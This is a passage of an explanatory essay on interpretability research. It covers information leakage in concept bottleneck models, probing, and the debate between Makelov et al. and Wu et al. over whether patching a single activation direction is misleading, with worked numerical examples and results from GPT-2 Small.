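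In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked whether predicted concepts were more useful than the true ones, starting with the concepts least correlated with the answer. They found no strong link between how accurate the concepts were and how well they scored on several other measures of quality.

### When apparent doubt is a code

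Leakage is a side effect in sequential training, but joint training can reward it. Suppose a model must decide whether Ann or Ben wrote a digit, and its only middle layer is a membership vector over the ten digits. All the training images are clear 4s. Training could lead the first network to assign memberships in "4", "9" and "7" of 0.97, 0.00 and 0.03 to Ann's 4s, and 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03 to Ben's. The second network could then identify the writer from the vector every time.

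The largest entry is always "4", so by the usual measure the concepts are perfectly accurate. The concept loss is 0.03 nats for Ann's digits and 0.60 for Ben's. With $\lambda = 0.1$, using the code adds about 0.03 nats to the average total loss, while knowing the writer removes up to 0.69, so training favours the code. Someone who looked at the vectors would conclude that Ben's 4s look like 9s, although the 0.42 only identifies Ben as the writer.

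Mahinpei and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in a trained model. Each input in their dataset depended on three independent random numbers, and the task was to decide whether at least two of them were positive. The model had concept scores for only the first two. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer; otherwise it depends on the third, which is positive half the time. Perfect knowledge of the two concepts therefore allows at most 75% accuracy, but the jointly trained model exceeded 90%.

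Its scores identified their own concepts very well, with a positive case scoring higher than a negative one with probability 0.97 for one concept and 0.98 for the other. But each score also ranked cases by the sign of the third number with probability about 0.75, when it should have been 0.5, the value for a score with no information about that sign. This information was in variations in the scores that would look like differences in confidence. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also warn that jointly trained scores do not match the concept network's true confidence.

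### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales", for example, will do badly if it can use only the concepts on its list. Its designers can accept the lower accuracy or let other information through.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The extra information must make up for what the concept list lacks, and the information about each named concept must stay in the part of the vector that a user can edit. To encourage this, training adds a loss that measures the model's task errors when every concept score is set to its true value.

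The main test used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the 112 available concepts. It compared a restricted model, which could use only those 22 concepts, with a leaky model, which also had 500 unlabelled activations that could carry other information. The leaky model identified 73% of the birds correctly and the restricted model 48%, but their concept scores were almost equally accurate. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two restricted models with different seeds shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the additional loss shared only 2.01 with the restricted model.

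This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts in much the same way as a restricted one. But comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much 500 smaller ones contribute together. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the restricted one was wrong, probably because of the unlabelled activations. If the leaky model is uncertain about one of these birds, the cause may lie outside the concept scores.

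Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a restricted model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This is a strong argument for building leaky models, but a weaker one for claiming that the displayed scores explain a particular decision.

### Replacing the vector

A researcher can directly test whether the memberships explain the model's uncertainty by replacing the vector. Suppose a middle layer computes memberships for the ten digits, and a later layer decides whether the digit is odd or even. If the memberships are 0.55 for "4", 0.42 for "9" and 0.03 for "7", the later layer should give "even" a probability of 0.55, because 4 is the only even digit of the three. Changing the memberships to 0.97, 0.00 and 0.03 should raise this probability to 0.97. The model's answer is "even" in both cases, so the researcher has to measure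 its confidence as well.

The table shows what should happen to the probability of "even" after three replacements.

| New numbers for 4, 9 and 7 | The numbers mean what their labels say | Only the largest entry matters | The numbers are a code | The vector is not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.00, 0.03 | Rises to 0.97 | No change | Could change either way | No change |
| 0.55, 0.00, 0.45 | Stays at 0.55 | No change | Could change either way | No change |
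| 0.00, 0.97, 0.03 | Falls to 0 | Answer changes to "odd" | Could change either way | No change |

The middle row is a control that moves 0.42 from "9" to "7". Both digits are odd, so the probability should stay at 0.55. A change would mean that the later layer uses the difference between 9 and 7 for something other than deciding whether the digit is odd.

An artificial vector can cause problems because the later layer may never have received an exact zero in training. A better replacement is the vector the model computed for a real, clear 4. If there is a side channel, the probability may move only part of the way toward its value for the clear 4, and how far it moves indicates how much of the decision passes through the vector.

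Models don't always respond to such changes. Espinosa Zarlenga found that some leaky models with incomplete concept lists almost completely stopped responding to corrected concept scores, although adding the extra training loss fixed this.

Responding correctly to a true concept value is not conclusive either, because a model can do so while displaying a less reliable value of its own. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga assigned one neuron in an ordinary network to each concept. The network was never trained to match these neurons' activations to the concepts, but its training included the loss computed with true concept values in their place. It learned to respond correctly when someone set the neurons to true values. Without intervention, the activations ranked photographs with the concept above those without it only 81% of the time, compared with about 94% for the models with trained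 concept scores. Researchers therefore also need to check the unedited vectors against the true concepts.

### Information that is present but unused

If a model has no membership layer, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal activations. For example, a probe might use a digit classifier's activations to predict how human readers would split between "4" and "9" when labeling an image. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain this information, but the digit classifier may not use it.

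A network with three hidden units shows how this is possible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For an input $x$, the hidden units have the values

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$$

and the output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

A probe on $h_1$ would recover $x$ perfectly, but changing $h_1$ would have no effect on the output because its weight is zero.

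The same concern applies to large models. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that studying activations in isolation tends to find features of the activations rather than the features that the model's computations use. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, trained probes to predict whether language models had answered questions correctly. They found useful information even in parts of the internal state that have little influence on the output, though it added almost nothing to what the other parts contained. They did not change the activations to see whether the models used this information, but they recommend such tests, because changing a signal that a model uses should change its behaviour.

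### The dispute over changing a single direction

Copying activations from one input into a model's run on another is known as activation patching. Replacing an ambiguous digit's vector with that of a clear 4 is one example. In large networks, where a property may be spread over many neurons, researchers often patch only one direction in the space of activations. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

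$$\text{act}_B + (v\cdot\text{act}_A - v\cdot\text{act}_B)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues show that this can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Suppose the three-unit network receives an input of 1, and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would for an input of 5. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along this direction. In fact, $h_1$ never affects the output, and $h_2$ is zero for every real input. The patch changed the output by using the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, a route the network doesn't normally use.

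They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to finish a sentence about two people with the right name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a bottle of milk, so the right answer is "Mary". They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and checked whether the model switched to the wrong name.

| Patched activations | Answers that switched | Average reduction in the log-odds of the right name |
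|---|---|---|
| All of one processing layer | 0.0% | −8% |
| One direction in that layer | 4.2% | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 0.2% | 13.5% |
| One direction in the model's main information stream | 74.8% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 63.1% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole layer did not shift the model toward the wrong name at all, but patching one direction within it nearly halved the model's preference for the right name. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the main stream kept most of its effect under the same test, and further experiments supported its role in the model's choice of name.

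In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test would reject $h_3$, the unit that carries the input in the small network. By their calculation, patching from 5 into 1 along only the part of $h_3$ that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5.

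That figure depends on leaving this part shorter than length 1, which the patching formula requires. Rescaling it to that length gives an output of 5, so $h_3$ passes the test. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic shows that it makes it smaller.) The misleading direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also passes, because with a single output, the relevant part of any direction is the same after rescaling. The small network therefore can't show whether the test is reliable. Makelov and colleagues themselves call its division into used and unused directions artificial, since describing the hidden units with different axes can swap which directions count as used.

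Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. They consider a 4% switch rate a null result and say their own studies routinely find much higher rates. They also point out that the reduction in log-odds can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by half, but the model's behaviour hardly changes.

GPT-2 typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 in this task. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% would lower this to about 6 to 1, so the answer would usually stay the same, but the model would be much less confident. That change matters for a claim about the causes of uncertainty, even if no answers switch.

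The two sides later came closer to agreement. Atticus Geiger, who worked on the reply, also co-wrote the conference version with Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). In it, they attribute the problem to "naïve approaches" and say the effect seems strongest when the search for a direction overfits a small dataset. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend searching with many examples and testing on new ones.

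Searching an ordinary network for a direction "between 4 and 9" may find one that the network never uses on its own. This may have happened if patching that direction from a clear 4 into an ambiguous digit raises the network's confidence, but patching the whole layer does not. Replacing a complete membership vector carries less of this risk because it involves no search for a direction.
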